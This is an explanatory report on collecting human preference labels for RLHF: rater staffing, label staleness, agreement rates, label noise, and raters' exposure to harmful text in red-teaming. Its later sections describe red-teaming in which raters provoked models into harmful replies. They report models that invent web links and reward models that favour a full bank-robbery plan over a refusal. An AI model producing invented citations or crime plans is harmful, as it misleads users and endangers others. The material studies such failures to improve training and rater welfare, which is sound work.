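Evaluating the new policy during the next batch saves two days, but in ordinary collection the conversation usually continues from the response the rater preferred, so the stronger model writes more of the history that both models must continue. When Meta compared two versions of its character model, it instead chose at random which response to continue from.

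Skipping evaluation is riskier. The twelfth version of Meta's character model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on user conversations, as judged by a reward model, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long test with randomly chosen users, one of the two measures of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Checking the win rate needs no raters and could keep a developer from using a whole batch of labels on a policy it will soon abandon.

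### How many raters a batch needs

Throughput is the number of comparisons that a group of raters delivers in a given time. For one week,

throughput = raters × hours per rater × 60 / minutes per comparison.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of raters needed for a batch of known size. Llama 2's last weekly batch had 249,356 comparisons. At an assumed five minutes each, they would take about 20,800 hours, which would require about 520 people working 40 hours that week. The number of raters is proportional to the time per comparison, which Meta did not publish.

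| Minutes per comparison | Total hours | Raters at 40 hours a week | Raters at 25 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,300 | 210 | 330 |
| 5 | 20,800 | 520 | 830 |
| 10 | 41,600 | 1,040 | 1,660 |

Two minutes per comparison is probably too short, since reading an average pair of responses from that batch would take most of that time. Ten minutes might suit difficult prompts with facts to check. Forty hours a week per rater is also optimistic, since raters take breaks, read announcements and wait for slow models, and many work part-time.

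At five minutes per comparison, Llama 2's first batch would have needed only 12 full-time raters, and the average batch about 210. A developer could have hired 210 people at the start and collected the same total in 14 equal batches. This would have been easier to staff, but the first batch would have been 18 times as large, and all of its labels would have been for responses from Meta's earliest and weakest models. Growing the workforce puts more of the labels on later policies but requires hurried recruiting. Between the eleventh and twelfth batches, the number of raters needed would have jumped from about 285 to 378.

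### What label lag does

In the ten-day calendar, raters work on days 2 to 6, and the label lag ends when the developer refits the reward model on their choices on day 8. If the policy generates responses while raters chat with it, the lag is six working days for the first day's labels and two for the last day's. If the developer generates all the responses on day 1, the lag is seven working days for every label. By the end of day 10, a new policy has replaced the one the raters judged.

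Under this calendar, raters also have no new policy to judge for half of the ten days. The developer can deal with this in three ways.

The developer can have the raters wait for the newest policy, so that all the labels are on its outputs. At the $15 hourly wage assumed earlier, a week of waiting costs $312,000 for 520 people. If the vendor moves them to another customer's project instead, the developer may not get the same people back.

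The developer can have raters keep judging the old policy. Labels from days 7 to 10 arrive too late for the current refit and go into the next one, on day 18, when they are 8 to 11 working days old. By then the developer is training a policy two versions later than the one the raters judged. Meta collected nearly three batches for each version of Llama 2, so it probably accepted a similar lag.

A team can also put several snapshots of the model into the interface, as Anthropic and Meta both did. A snapshot from the middle of the current training run can reach raters before the run ends, which shortens the lag a little. But with more snapshots, each one gets fewer labels. Four snapshots make six possible pairings, and only three include the newest model.

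It is hard to say how much harm a few days of lag does, because the published evidence covers weeks and months. Meta's character project dated its batches of preference labels September 23, October 18, November 18 and December 29, 2024. Meta scored the December batch with reward models fitted at each stage, which gives a rough test of how labels age.

| Newest labels in the reward model's training data | Age at the December batch | Accuracy, stored conversations | Accuracy, live chats |
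|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 97 days | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| October 18 | 72 days | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| November 18 | 41 days | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| December 29 | 0 days | 74.2% | 66.9% |

Most of the loss had happened by 41 days, and another month or two added a few more points. Age explains only part of the pattern, since the later reward models also had more labels. Even so, a developer probably loses more by delaying a batch for a month to get perfectly fresh responses than by training on week-old labels.

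Prompts go out of date too. Meta trained two copies of the same character model by reinforcement learning, one on conversations users had held with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on users, the first copy did 1.6% better on engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 10.6% better on engagement depth (how much they used them when they did). A developer with users can refresh its prompts this way without asking raters for new labels.

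### Vendor contracts

Many developers buy labels through a vendor, which recruits and manages the raters. According to Lambert, vendors have a limited supply of raters and give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new customer may have to wait. The customer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions that cover unusual cases. Customers need to book weeks ahead for raters in high-demand subjects, such as mathematics and coding. Lambert compares the vendors' planning to how AI labs schedule computing jobs on their clusters weeks or months in advance. A customer that postpones its order by two weeks may therefore lose its raters to another customer.

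Vendors can also cause delays. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what their contracts required until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

His example of a smaller contract has weekly deliveries for six weeks. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks for calibration, and the buyer hopes to see the labels improve its model by week 4 or 5. The buyer then has one or two deliveries left to act on what it has learned. With two-week rounds, raters would judge the starting policy in weeks 1 and 2, its successor in weeks 3 and 4, and a third policy in weeks 5 and 6, so the contract has time for two updates. If the first model is two weeks late and the end date doesn't move, there is time for only one.

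Lambert says that the buyer's training software, evaluations and plans for using the data all have to be in place before collection starts. Otherwise the buyer takes too long to tell the vendor what to improve, and the labels go stale. He adds in a set of lecture slides, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that even simple preference data needs an existing, robust training recipe. A dry run on public comparisons would test most of this before raters start.

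A developer is in the worst position when it has booked raters but has no model it trusts, as happened at Hugging Face. It is probably better to show raters responses from an older policy that works than from a new one that doesn't, because the developer will discard the broken policy and later policies may never produce similar responses. The developer can also use a related model, as Meta did with its multilingual expert before the main Llama 3 model was ready.

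If the instructions aren't ready, a small group can keep piloting them while the other raters do work that doesn't depend on the current policy, such as writing prompts or example answers. Lambert notes that buying example answers is less urgent, since they don't have to match what the model currently writes. Buyers are better off negotiating the right to swap tasks before signing, because a vendor has little reason to grant it later.

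### Onboarding, turnover and new instructions

New raters take time to become productive. Developers seldom publish how many raters leave, so these figures are assumptions. Suppose that 10% of 520 raters leave each week, and that one recruit in four fails the qualification test, as two of eight did in Hakimi and colleagues' study. The developer then has to test about 70 recruits to replace 52 people. At eight hours each, this takes 560 hours, the equivalent of 14 full-time raters. If the 52 newcomers work at half speed in their first week, the batch loses the output of another 26 full-time raters. The combined loss is nearly 8% of the workforce, so a schedule with no slack would slip every week.

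Changing the instructions also takes time away from labeling. At five minutes per comparison, a one-hour briefing for 520 raters takes as much time as 6,240 comparisons, about 2.5% of Llama 2's last batch. The larger problem is what to do with the labels collected under the old instructions. The developer can drop them or train on a mix of old and new labels. It can also pay raters to judge a sample again under the new instructions, to see how many choices change. Rejudging 5% of Llama 2's first ten batches would mean about 32,000 comparisons, or 67 weeks of full-time work for one person.

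Meta's character team avoided most of this by keeping its guidelines consistent from batch to batch. *CharacterFlywheel* credits that decision for the reward model not getting worse on old batches as new ones were added. The reward model's accuracy on the September batch of stored conversations was 72.5% when the batch was new and 74.2% three batches later. This is only indirect support, since the team ran no comparison in which the guidelines changed.

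Raters also answered specific questions about the responses, and Meta changed these as new features and failures appeared. Two questions stayed throughout: whether the response was a mistaken refusal, and whether it repeated a stock phrase or pattern. When the twelfth version began to overuse emojis, Meta adjusted the guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell in the next three versions. Keeping the main comparison fixed while changing the other questions seems a sensible compromise.

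### The pace of two recent projects

Skywork AI's raters worked far more slowly than Meta's had for Llama 2. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 trained raters, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At that pace, Llama 2's last batch alone would have taken 83 to 125 weeks.

The time per label doesn't explain this. Each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes, so even at five minutes each, 3,000 pairs would take 250 hours, or about 13 hours a week for each member of a team of 19. Either the raters worked on labeling part-time or the per-pair times leave out a lot of other work. Several of the researchers also worked as unpaid raters to speed up labeling. They had language models check answers to objective questions in advance so that raters didn't have to check them one at a time.

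Skywork could label slowly because its raters judged existing responses from public datasets, and no policy was in training whose changes would make the labels stale. But Liu and colleagues tested the value of each component only on the first of the project's eight cycles of labeling and retraining, partly because labeling took so long.

Meta's character project updated its model only about once a month, even after its product launched in July 2024. It produced seven versions between January and July 2024 and eight more between August 2024 and April 2025. Its four dated batches of labels were 25 to 41 days apart. Each update after the launch went through a seven-day test on users, which took about a fifth of the average interval between versions. Llama 2's labels arrived every week, but its policy changed only about every three weeks. Of the projects with published schedules, only Anthropic's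 in 2022 retrained its policy every week, with about 4,400 new comparisons each time. At five minutes per comparison, that would take about nine full-time raters.

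## Label quality when a batch is due every week

On a weekly schedule, a developer has about a day to decide whether a batch of labels is good enough to train on. The quickest check is the agreement rate, which is how often two judges choose the same response in the same comparison. The judges may be two raters, or a rater and a member of the developer's staff. Developers use "quality" to mean either of these agreement rates, and also to mean their ultimate goal of labels that improve the model. A batch can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

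### How the measures come apart

If every rater picks the longer answer, the raters agree with one another 100% of the time and the reward model learns to reward length. If staff prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, raters and staff agree only 60% of the time. OpenAI's first summarization project had a milder version of this problem. Stiennon and colleagues report that the raters considered its summaries high-quality, while the researchers considered them fairly low-quality. At Anthropic, raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though their instructions warned about invented links. Bai and colleagues say such links are probably one of the simplest lies to debunk.

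Labels can also have high agreement and be of little use for training. If a batch pairs good answers with gibberish, raters and staff will agree on nearly every pair, but the reward model already predicts those choices and learns almost nothing from them. A batch that pairs good answers from the latest policy with each other will have much lower agreement, but it may be the only batch with information about what the policy now writes.

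A developer can measure the usefulness of new labels directly by fitting one reward model with them and one without, training a policy against each, and having people compare the two policies. This takes most of a week, so few teams could do it for every batch. The people comparing the policies should not be the raters who supplied the labels. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because the model may have learned their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues ran a preliminary check on InstructGPT with raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters who had.

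### What the projects measured

Two more recent projects measured agreement using several raters per pair. *HREF* (2024), a study of ways to evaluate how well language models follow instructions, had four raters judge each pair. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used undergraduate and graduate students as raters.

| Project | Judges | Task | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and raters | Chat, about 320 comparisons | About 63% |
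| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and raters | Reddit summaries | 77% ± 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and other researchers | Reddit summaries | 73% ± 4% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters and other raters | Reddit summaries | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced training data | Instructions | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced none | Instructions | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
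| *HREF* | Each rater and the other three | Instructions, 11 categories | 59.5% to 74.3%, average 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Raters and other raters | Helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Raters and other raters | Harmlessness | 86% |

Bai and colleagues call their 63% poor next to the results of Stiennon and Ouyang and their colleagues. Only the 77% in the table's second row measures the same thing, because Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among raters. A rater can check a summary of fewer than 48 tokens against the original post, but has no such reference for an open conversation. OpenAI had also trained its summary raters to match the researchers' judgments, which Anthropic had not done. The 63% comes from 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about five points. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was a bad one, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it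 than on the full test set.

How often researchers agree with one another suggests how much agreement a developer can expect from raters. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summary pairs. Their raters agreed with them slightly more often, though the difference is within the margin of error. A team that demanded 90% agreement on such a task would probably reject good raters.

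Ouyang and colleagues screened the raters who produced training data but not a second group, whose members agreed with one another more often. If the two groups judged similar pairs, screening did not raise agreement.

Ziegler and colleagues' figures look far worse than any of these. The researchers agreed with their vendor's raters on 38% of the happy-passage comparisons and 46% of the Reddit summaries. But these raters were picking the best of four responses, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time instead of 50%. A rough correction is

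(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This gives 0.17 and 0.28 for Ziegler and colleagues, 0.26 for Bai and colleagues, and 0.54 for the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues report. By this measure, the raters in the 2019 summary task (0.28) matched the researchers about as well as Anthropic's raters did (0.26).

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues report Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. On helpfulness, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the two models were closely matched, as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were, and highest when one was clearly better. These scores come from the final human evaluation, in which three raters scored each pair on a seven-point scale, although people often quote them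 as the quality of Llama 2's preference data. Touvron and colleagues give no agreement figure for the training labels.

In the safety evaluation, the agreement statistic ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, with an average of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's responses. It was lower for models that often gave unsafe answers. Raters therefore probably agreed so often on Llama 2-Chat partly because few of its responses gave them anything to disagree about.

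### How much a noisy label is worth

Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and a rater identifies it with probability p. If either response is equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the label carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A label that is always right carries one bit of information, and a coin flip carries none. A label that is right 63% of the time carries about 0.05 bits, and one that is right 77% of the time carries about 0.22. A developer would need about 4.5 labels at 63% to get as much information as one at 77%, so 4,400 comparisons in a week at 63% would provide about as much information as 1,000 at 77%.

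These numbers treat agreement with researchers as accuracy, which assumes that the researchers are always right. If researchers and raters are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, they agree at a rate of p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then means that each is right about 75% of the time, and a label carries 0.20 bits, four times as much as when researchers are assumed to be always right. At 77% agreement, each is right about 87% of the time, and a label carries 0.44 bits. The independence assumption is doubtful too. If researchers and raters both tend to fall for a fluent wrong answer, they agree more often than the formula predicts.

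Anthropic's largest reward model is evidence that noisy labels can still be useful. It learned from raters' choices, yet on the 320 comparisons it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Random mistakes partly cancel when a model fits tens of thousands of comparisons, so it can be more reliable than the people it learned from, although mistakes that most raters share don't cancel.

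### Three raters on one pair, or one rater on three

If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

The majority label from the three raters carries 0.25 bits of information. If they had judged three different pairs instead, each label would have carried 0.12 bits, for a total of 0.36. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the information from the repeated pair to 0.31 bits, still less than from three separate pairs. Separate pairs also give the reward model three prompts to learn from instead of one.

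Judging one pair three times and judging three separate pairs are closer in value when raters write the prompts. Suppose a comparison takes three minutes, one of them spent writing the message. Three separate comparisons take nine minutes, but one comparison with two extra judges takes seven, because the message is written only once. The repeated pair yields slightly more information per minute (0.044 bits against 0.040) if the developer keeps the vote count, but less (0.035) if the developer keeps only the majority label.

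Repeating pairs helps less in practice than this calculation predicts. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, it would have risen to 81%. Some of the shortfall could come from the researchers' own errors, and some from mistakes the raters shared, which more votes would not fix.

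### Controls and the days they take

How long checks take depends on the team. The estimates here assume a small team of ten raters, each working 40 hours a week and spending five minutes per comparison. The team labels 960 comparisons a day, or 4,800 in a five-day batch.

**Qualification tests** take place before the batch, so they delay only new raters. *HREF* gave 50 people ten easy pairs, required at least nine right answers, and kept 16 as raters. Someone who guesses passes such a test about 1% of the time, and someone who judges easy pairs correctly 95% of the time passes 91% of the time. The test therefore screens out people who don't read the responses, but it doesn't measure how well raters judge difficult pairs.

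Meta gave candidates four tests when choosing annotators for Llama 2. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing, and the second had 42 questions on topics such as sensitive subjects and ranking answers. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and the team read the responses. A person who matched the team 77% of the time, like OpenAI's summary raters, would pass the third test only about 13% of the time. Either its questions were clearer than ordinary comparisons, or Meta was turning away people as good as those raters. Such a test also favors people who overlook the same things the team does.

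Anthropic's researchers spot-checked raters' writing instead of filtering labels. They had tried having raters review one another's conversations, but raters who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choices in those conversations were harder. Removing the low scorers would have removed some of the most valuable conversations. The researchers also considered judging raters by how well they reviewed others' work, but those scores matched the researchers' own spot-checks poorly. Frequent model updates made all these scores harder to interpret. A researcher can read ten conversations from each of ten raters in about five hours, at three minutes per conversation, without holding up the labeling.

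**Pairs with known answers** let a developer score each rater directly. Preparing 50 such pairs from the new policy's responses takes three staff members about half a day each, if all three judge every pair. They can reuse old pairs instead, but these go out of date as the policy changes.

A week isn't long enough to measure each rater's accuracy reliably. If each rater labels 24 pairs with known answers, a score of 77% has a margin of error of 17 points, so developers can't tell a 77% rater from a 63% one. Getting the margin down to seven points takes about 139 pairs per rater, or 29% of the working week. Developers can combine scores over several batches, but by then they have trained on the early labels.

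The choice of known pairs also affects the result. *RMB* tested AI judges on a "golden set" of pairs on which all three raters agreed. If each rater is right 70% of the time, all three agree on only 37% of pairs, and they are right on 93% of those. The answers are therefore fairly reliable, but the set leaves out most of the difficult pairs.

A developer can show the same pair to the same rater on different days to test consistency. Repeating 5% of the batch this way takes a quarter of a day, but a rater who always picks the longer answer will still be perfectly consistent. The developer can instead give a tenth of the pairs to three raters each, which takes an extra day.

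**Several raters with outlier removal** is the most thorough control and the slowest. A developer might start with three raters per pair, add two more when the three disagree, and keep the three judgments that agree most. If raters are right 70% of the time, this takes an average of 4.3 judgments per pair and gives labels that are 84% accurate. Removing outliers also makes the agreement rate meaningless, because when five people choose between two responses, at least three always agree. Even five raters flipping coins would show 100% agreement after outlier removal. Graded scores reduce this distortion but don't eliminate it.

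| Control | What it can catch | Extra working days for ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | People who can't do the task or don't read | None, but new raters start late |
| Reading raters' conversations | Lazy or repetitive prompts | None |
| 24 known pairs per rater | Raters who are guessing | 0.25, plus half a day of staff time |
| Showing 5% of pairs twice | Inconsistent raters | 0.25 |
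| Three raters on a tenth of pairs | A change in agreement across the batch | 1 |
| Three raters on every pair | Random mistakes | 10 |
| Three to five raters, outliers removed | Random mistakes | About 16 |

The developer could avoid the extra days in the last two rows by hiring more raters, but would need 30 to 43 people instead of ten. For a weekly batch, reading conversations and giving a tenth of the pairs to three raters probably improve label quality the most for the time they take.

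Outsiders can't easily check which of these controls improve a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases it lists are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The textbook also warns that raters may favor a response for its opening words, length, formatting or flattery, which rating instructions seldom mention. These biases can raise agreement between raters while making the labels worse.

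### Raters who use a language model

A rater can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. The developer then unknowingly pays human prices for AI feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI collected the labels in the table above before ChatGPT existed, so the agreement rates in it are little evidence of how common this is now.

Agreement rates are a poor way to detect raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts. Suppose people agree with one another on 70% of pairs and with a certain chatbot on 65%, and the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If 30% of raters copy the chatbot, the overall agreement rate is 70.6%, almost the same as when nobody copies. If 60% copy it, the rate rises to 78%, and the developer may conclude that the vendor's raters have improved.

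Other signals are imperfect too. A rater who chooses within seconds may be copying, but Skywork AI's trained raters took as little as ten seconds on some pairs. Software can flag pasted text, but Anthropic encouraged its raters to paste in documents for the model to rewrite or discuss. Reading raters' messages may reveal that a model wrote their prompts, but not whether a model also chose the preferred response.

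A more direct test is to plant pairs on which popular chatbots are known to choose the wrong answer, such as a pair in which the more polished response contains a false claim. A rater who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a chatbot is probably copying it, or at least trusting it too much. Staff would have to find new pairs as chatbots improve.

Raters' use of language models is sometimes legitimate, as it was under Skywork AI's labeling rules. A developer that allows it should probably ask raters to report when they use one, so that it can compare those labels with the rest.

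### When raters change between batches

Developers often measure progress by having raters compare each new policy with its predecessor. A change in the raters can then look like a change in the model. Suppose the new policy's response is truly better on 70% of prompts. If raters identify the better response with probability p, the new policy's expected win rate is

0.5 + (2p − 1) × (0.7 − 0.5).

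If a new model gives a better response than its predecessor in 70% of comparisons, raters who are right 65% of the time will prefer it in 56% of them, a lead of about 42 Elo points. Raters who are right 80% of the time will prefer it in 62%, a lead of 85 points. If the second group replaced the first between two rounds with equal improvements, the second improvement would look twice as large as the first. Raters who become tired or careless would hide real progress.

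The mix of prompts also affects agreement. In *HREF*, agreement varied by nearly 15 points between categories, even though the same 16 raters labeled everything. A batch split evenly between the categories with the highest and lowest agreement would average 66.9%. If three quarters of the next batch came from the harder category, agreement would fall to 63.2% with the same raters. During Meta's rounds for Llama 2, the prompts, raters and models all changed at once, so the agreement rate for a whole batch isn't enough to separate their effects.

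A change of vendor might have a larger effect. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues observed that different platforms and vendors can produce "markedly different downstream model performance". They were discussing supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Differences between writers therefore show up directly in the model's own writing, whereas a preference label is only a choice between two texts that a model wrote. Vendors' preference labels may well differ too, but the Llama 2 results don't show by how much.

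The best safeguard is again a constant set of pairs that each new group of raters judges. The developer should compare results by category and keep separate records for new and experienced raters. The set has to be fairly large, because telling 72% agreement from 77% takes at least 580 pairs in each batch, or about 48 hours of rating at five minutes per pair. That is more than half a day per person every week for the ten-person team, but negligible for a vendor with 500 raters. If the new raters' choices on these pairs match the previous group's, the developer can more safely attribute a higher win rate to the model.

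## Raters' exposure to harmful outputs

Safety batches are harder even for careful raters because much of what they read is harmful. A reward model learns from labeled examples to give low scores to abuse or instructions for a crime, and a person has to read each example to label it.

Helpfulness labels don't teach reward models to prefer harmless responses, and collecting more of them would not correct this. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness comparisons and tested them on red-teaming comparisons, the models did much worse than chance, probably because a full plan for a bank robbery answers the request better than a refusal does.

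Bai and colleagues also tried a method that needs few or no harmful examples. It rejects requests that look unlike ordinary ones, and it caught most harmful requests. But it also rejects harmless requests that are unusual, and it can't teach the policy to answer risky questions well, which requires people to compare the policy's attempts.

### Choosing the more harmful reply

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic told raters to "make the AI behave badly". Each red-teaming conversation continued from the reply the rater picked as more harmful, so these conversations tended to get worse as they went on, unlike helpfulness conversations, which tended to get better.

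If 30% of replies are harmful and the two replies in a pair are independent, a rater who always picks the worse one continues from a harmful reply 51% of the time. A rater who always picks the better one does so only when both are harmful, which is 9% of the time. Raters have to read the first pair either way, but the instruction affects every later turn.

Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for having raters keep the more harmful of two replies. It gave raters twice as many chances per turn to catch harmful behavior, and it produced the labeled pairs they needed to train a reward model. Only the first reason depends on the instruction, since picking the less harmful reply would label the pair the same way. Bai and colleagues add that Anthropic wanted raters to be able to fully trick the model, because this suited its other research on harmful behavior.

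Bai and colleagues later regretted the effect on training, because after the first turn of a conversation the model learned from the labels only what to avoid. They had hoped it would act like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They recommend that other developers have raters mostly choose replies that improve the conversation.

In early versions of the experiment, raters sometimes found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior and then pick the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes. Meta still used this design for Llama 2. Anthropic's regret was about what the model learned, but having raters pick the least harmful reply would probably also spare them some harmful text in later turns.

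Anthropic warned raters that they might see upsetting content. It also frequently invited them to stop red-teaming and do the helpfulness task instead.

### How much harmful text Meta's raters read

Meta's safety labels make it possible to estimate raters' exposure. In 35% of the safety comparisons for Llama 2, both responses were unsafe. In another 18%, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. In the remaining 47%, both were safe. About 53% of comparisons therefore contained at least one unsafe response, and the share of all responses that were unsafe was

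(2 × 35 + 18) / 200 = 44%.

These shares leave out comparisons in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Meta excluded them because it believed safer responses were also better. If they made up 5% of all comparisons, the share of comparisons with at least one unsafe response would rise to about 55%, and the share of responses that were unsafe would stay at about 44%.

At five minutes per comparison, a rater doing only safety work would judge 96 pairs in an eight-hour day and read about 84 unsafe responses. Meta had roughly 100,000 safety examples. If each was a comparison with the same mix of safe and unsafe responses, raters read about 88,000 unsafe responses. Reading them would take about 1,070 hours if they were as long as the average Llama 2 response, though safety responses may have been shorter.

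"Unsafe" covered much more than disturbing text. Meta's risk categories included terrorism, human trafficking and self-harm, but also unqualified medical, financial and legal advice, where a missing disclaimer could count as a fault. Meta doesn't give the mix of categories in the comparisons, so the 44% is an upper limit on the share of responses that were disturbing. It also leaves out the provocative requests that raters had to think of, even for comparisons in which the model answered safely.

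### How Anthropic's raters felt

Ganguli and colleagues report that their raters generally enjoyed the work. The only figures they give come from a follow-up task, in which three people reviewed each of 1,000 red-teaming conversations. The researchers considered this task potentially riskier than provoking the model, because reviewers read harmful conversations they had not started.

After batches of this work, reviewers could rate how strongly they had felt each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

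| Feeling | Average rating | Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | 0.31 | Attentive | 1.73 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 | Active | 1.33 |
| Nervous | 0.24 | Alert | 1.02 |
| Afraid | 0.24 | Determined | 0.98 |
| Hostile | 0.16 | Inspired | 0.92 |

The averages show little distress, but they come from only 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it by hand in a Slack channel they shared with the reviewers, so answers came in irregularly. People who disliked the task could stop before answering. Some may also have been reluctant to complain to the team that gave them work, although the published answers omit names. The questions covered tasks the reviewers had just finished, so the survey would miss problems that appeared weeks later.

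Ganguli and colleagues mention surveys and informal feedback for the 324 people who provoked the model, but give no ratings. This is the larger gap, because *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on red-teamers' mental health, argues that provoking a model carries risks of its own. Unlike a content moderator, who reviews what other people have posted, a red-teamer plays a part in the conversation and helps create the distressing text. The red-teamer then records how harmful it was and starts again.

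Exposure was also very uneven. About 50 of the raters produced around 80% of the 38,961 conversations, or roughly 620 each. Raters reported getting the model to behave badly in about 35% of their attempts. If the busiest raters succeeded at that rate, each had around 220 such conversations. Split evenly among all 324 raters, the conversations would have come to about 120 each in total.

### Research, reporting and lawsuits

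Much of the evidence on psychological harm comes from content moderators. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a paper on how to tell crowdworkers about risks in advance, cites research that found moderate to severe distress among moderators. It adds that most research on how organizations can help covers full-time moderators with formal contracts, and that much less is known about crowdworkers. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists secondary trauma, burnout, changes in beliefs and post-traumatic stress disorder among the documented effects of content work.

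In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers consistently said that their employers did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. It is unclear how far these findings apply to people who compare text responses. The toll was particularly acute for those who worked with images and video, so text raters may fare better on average. The interviews show that the problem exists in some workplaces, but not how common it is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) calls for computer scientists and social scientists to study red-teaming together, to avoid repeating the mistakes made with content moderation. More than a year later, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited.

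Journalists have reported on a wider range of work. Kenyan workers labeled harmful text for a filter at OpenAI, but they classified passages and did not compare a new policy's responses, so their case is much stronger evidence about the effects of reading such text than about the effects of repeated preference rounds. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that underpaid Kenyan workers still do AI training and moderation, including for sex chatbots, and that the Data Labelers Association is campaigning against their conditions. Workers also see disturbing material outside safety work. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of autopsy reports, which a model can learn to write only after people have sorted and annotated material for it.

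In January 2025, six contractors in the United States filed a proposed class action over work on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs. They allege that Scale AI and two other firms failed to disclose accurately how disturbing the content was (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). They also allege that they suffered severe psychological harm, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, a summary on ClassAction.org. A National Law Review article on the case explains that people often have to label harmful content repeatedly before a model can recognize it.

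A $12.5 million settlement with Scale AI concerned wages and hours, so it doesn't resolve whether disturbing prompts harmed workers. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a law firm's account, reports that a San Francisco court gave the settlement preliminary approval. The firm describes the complaint about disturbing prompts as a separate suit. The settlement fund covers people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale AI disputed the claims.

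### Weighing the safeguards

Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed workers exposed to harmful content, and built much of their advice into the task. Anthropic's instructions described the content and the reasons for collecting it. Raters chose their own topics and could avoid any they found upsetting. The instructions also suggested taking breaks, limiting time on the task and alternating it with less harmful work.

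Consent depends on raters knowing what to expect. Reviewers of finished conversations could read a short preview of each one and skip it if they chose. Previews are harder to offer in a live round because nobody knows yet what the newest policy will write. A developer can generate and screen the responses in advance, but the labels are then slightly older when training begins. For live chats, the warning has to be general, and the option to leave at any point matters more.

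Being allowed to opt out is of little use to raters who would lose the day's income by doing so. Anthropic offered raters the helpfulness task, which was useful because it gave them other paid work. The two tasks should probably pay about the same. Higher pay for harmful content compensates people for reading it, but it also makes it harder to refuse, especially for those who most need the money.

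How a developer pays raters also affects whether they take breaks. The professionals whom Ganguli and colleagues consulted recommended paying for time, without quotas. Anthropic paid reviewers this way, but 307 of the 324 red-teamers came from Mechanical Turk, where pay was per task and breaks were unpaid. Paying per task affected the data too, because some raters finished more tasks by reusing one template for many attacks, such as asking for insults about one group after another.

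Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte* reports on recent complaints against Scale AI in four European countries, in which the privacy group noyb supports five freelancers. They allege that workers have 20 minutes for a task and lose half their pay if they take longer. The complaints are mainly about surveillance and working conditions, but this penalty would discourage workers from pausing after a disturbing conversation.

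Daily time limits reduce each person's exposure without reducing the total. If a developer halves the hours per rater, it needs twice as many raters for the same batch, so more people see harmful text. This helps if harm builds up with repeated exposure and people recover between short sessions, but not if a few severe examples cause most of the harm. Spreading the work also increases the chance of recruiting someone who is particularly vulnerable, so limits work best when raters can also choose their topics.

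A model can screen responses before anyone reads them. For some of its red-teaming, Anthropic used rejection sampling and showed raters only the two of 16 replies that its reward model scored as least harmful. Raters saw less harmful text, but this also removed many of the bad examples that the task was meant to collect, and the remaining replies tended to be evasive. It may be better to skip only the pairs on which the reward model is very confident, since training on their labels would improve it little. Raters would still need to check a small sample of the skipped pairs in case that confidence is misplaced.

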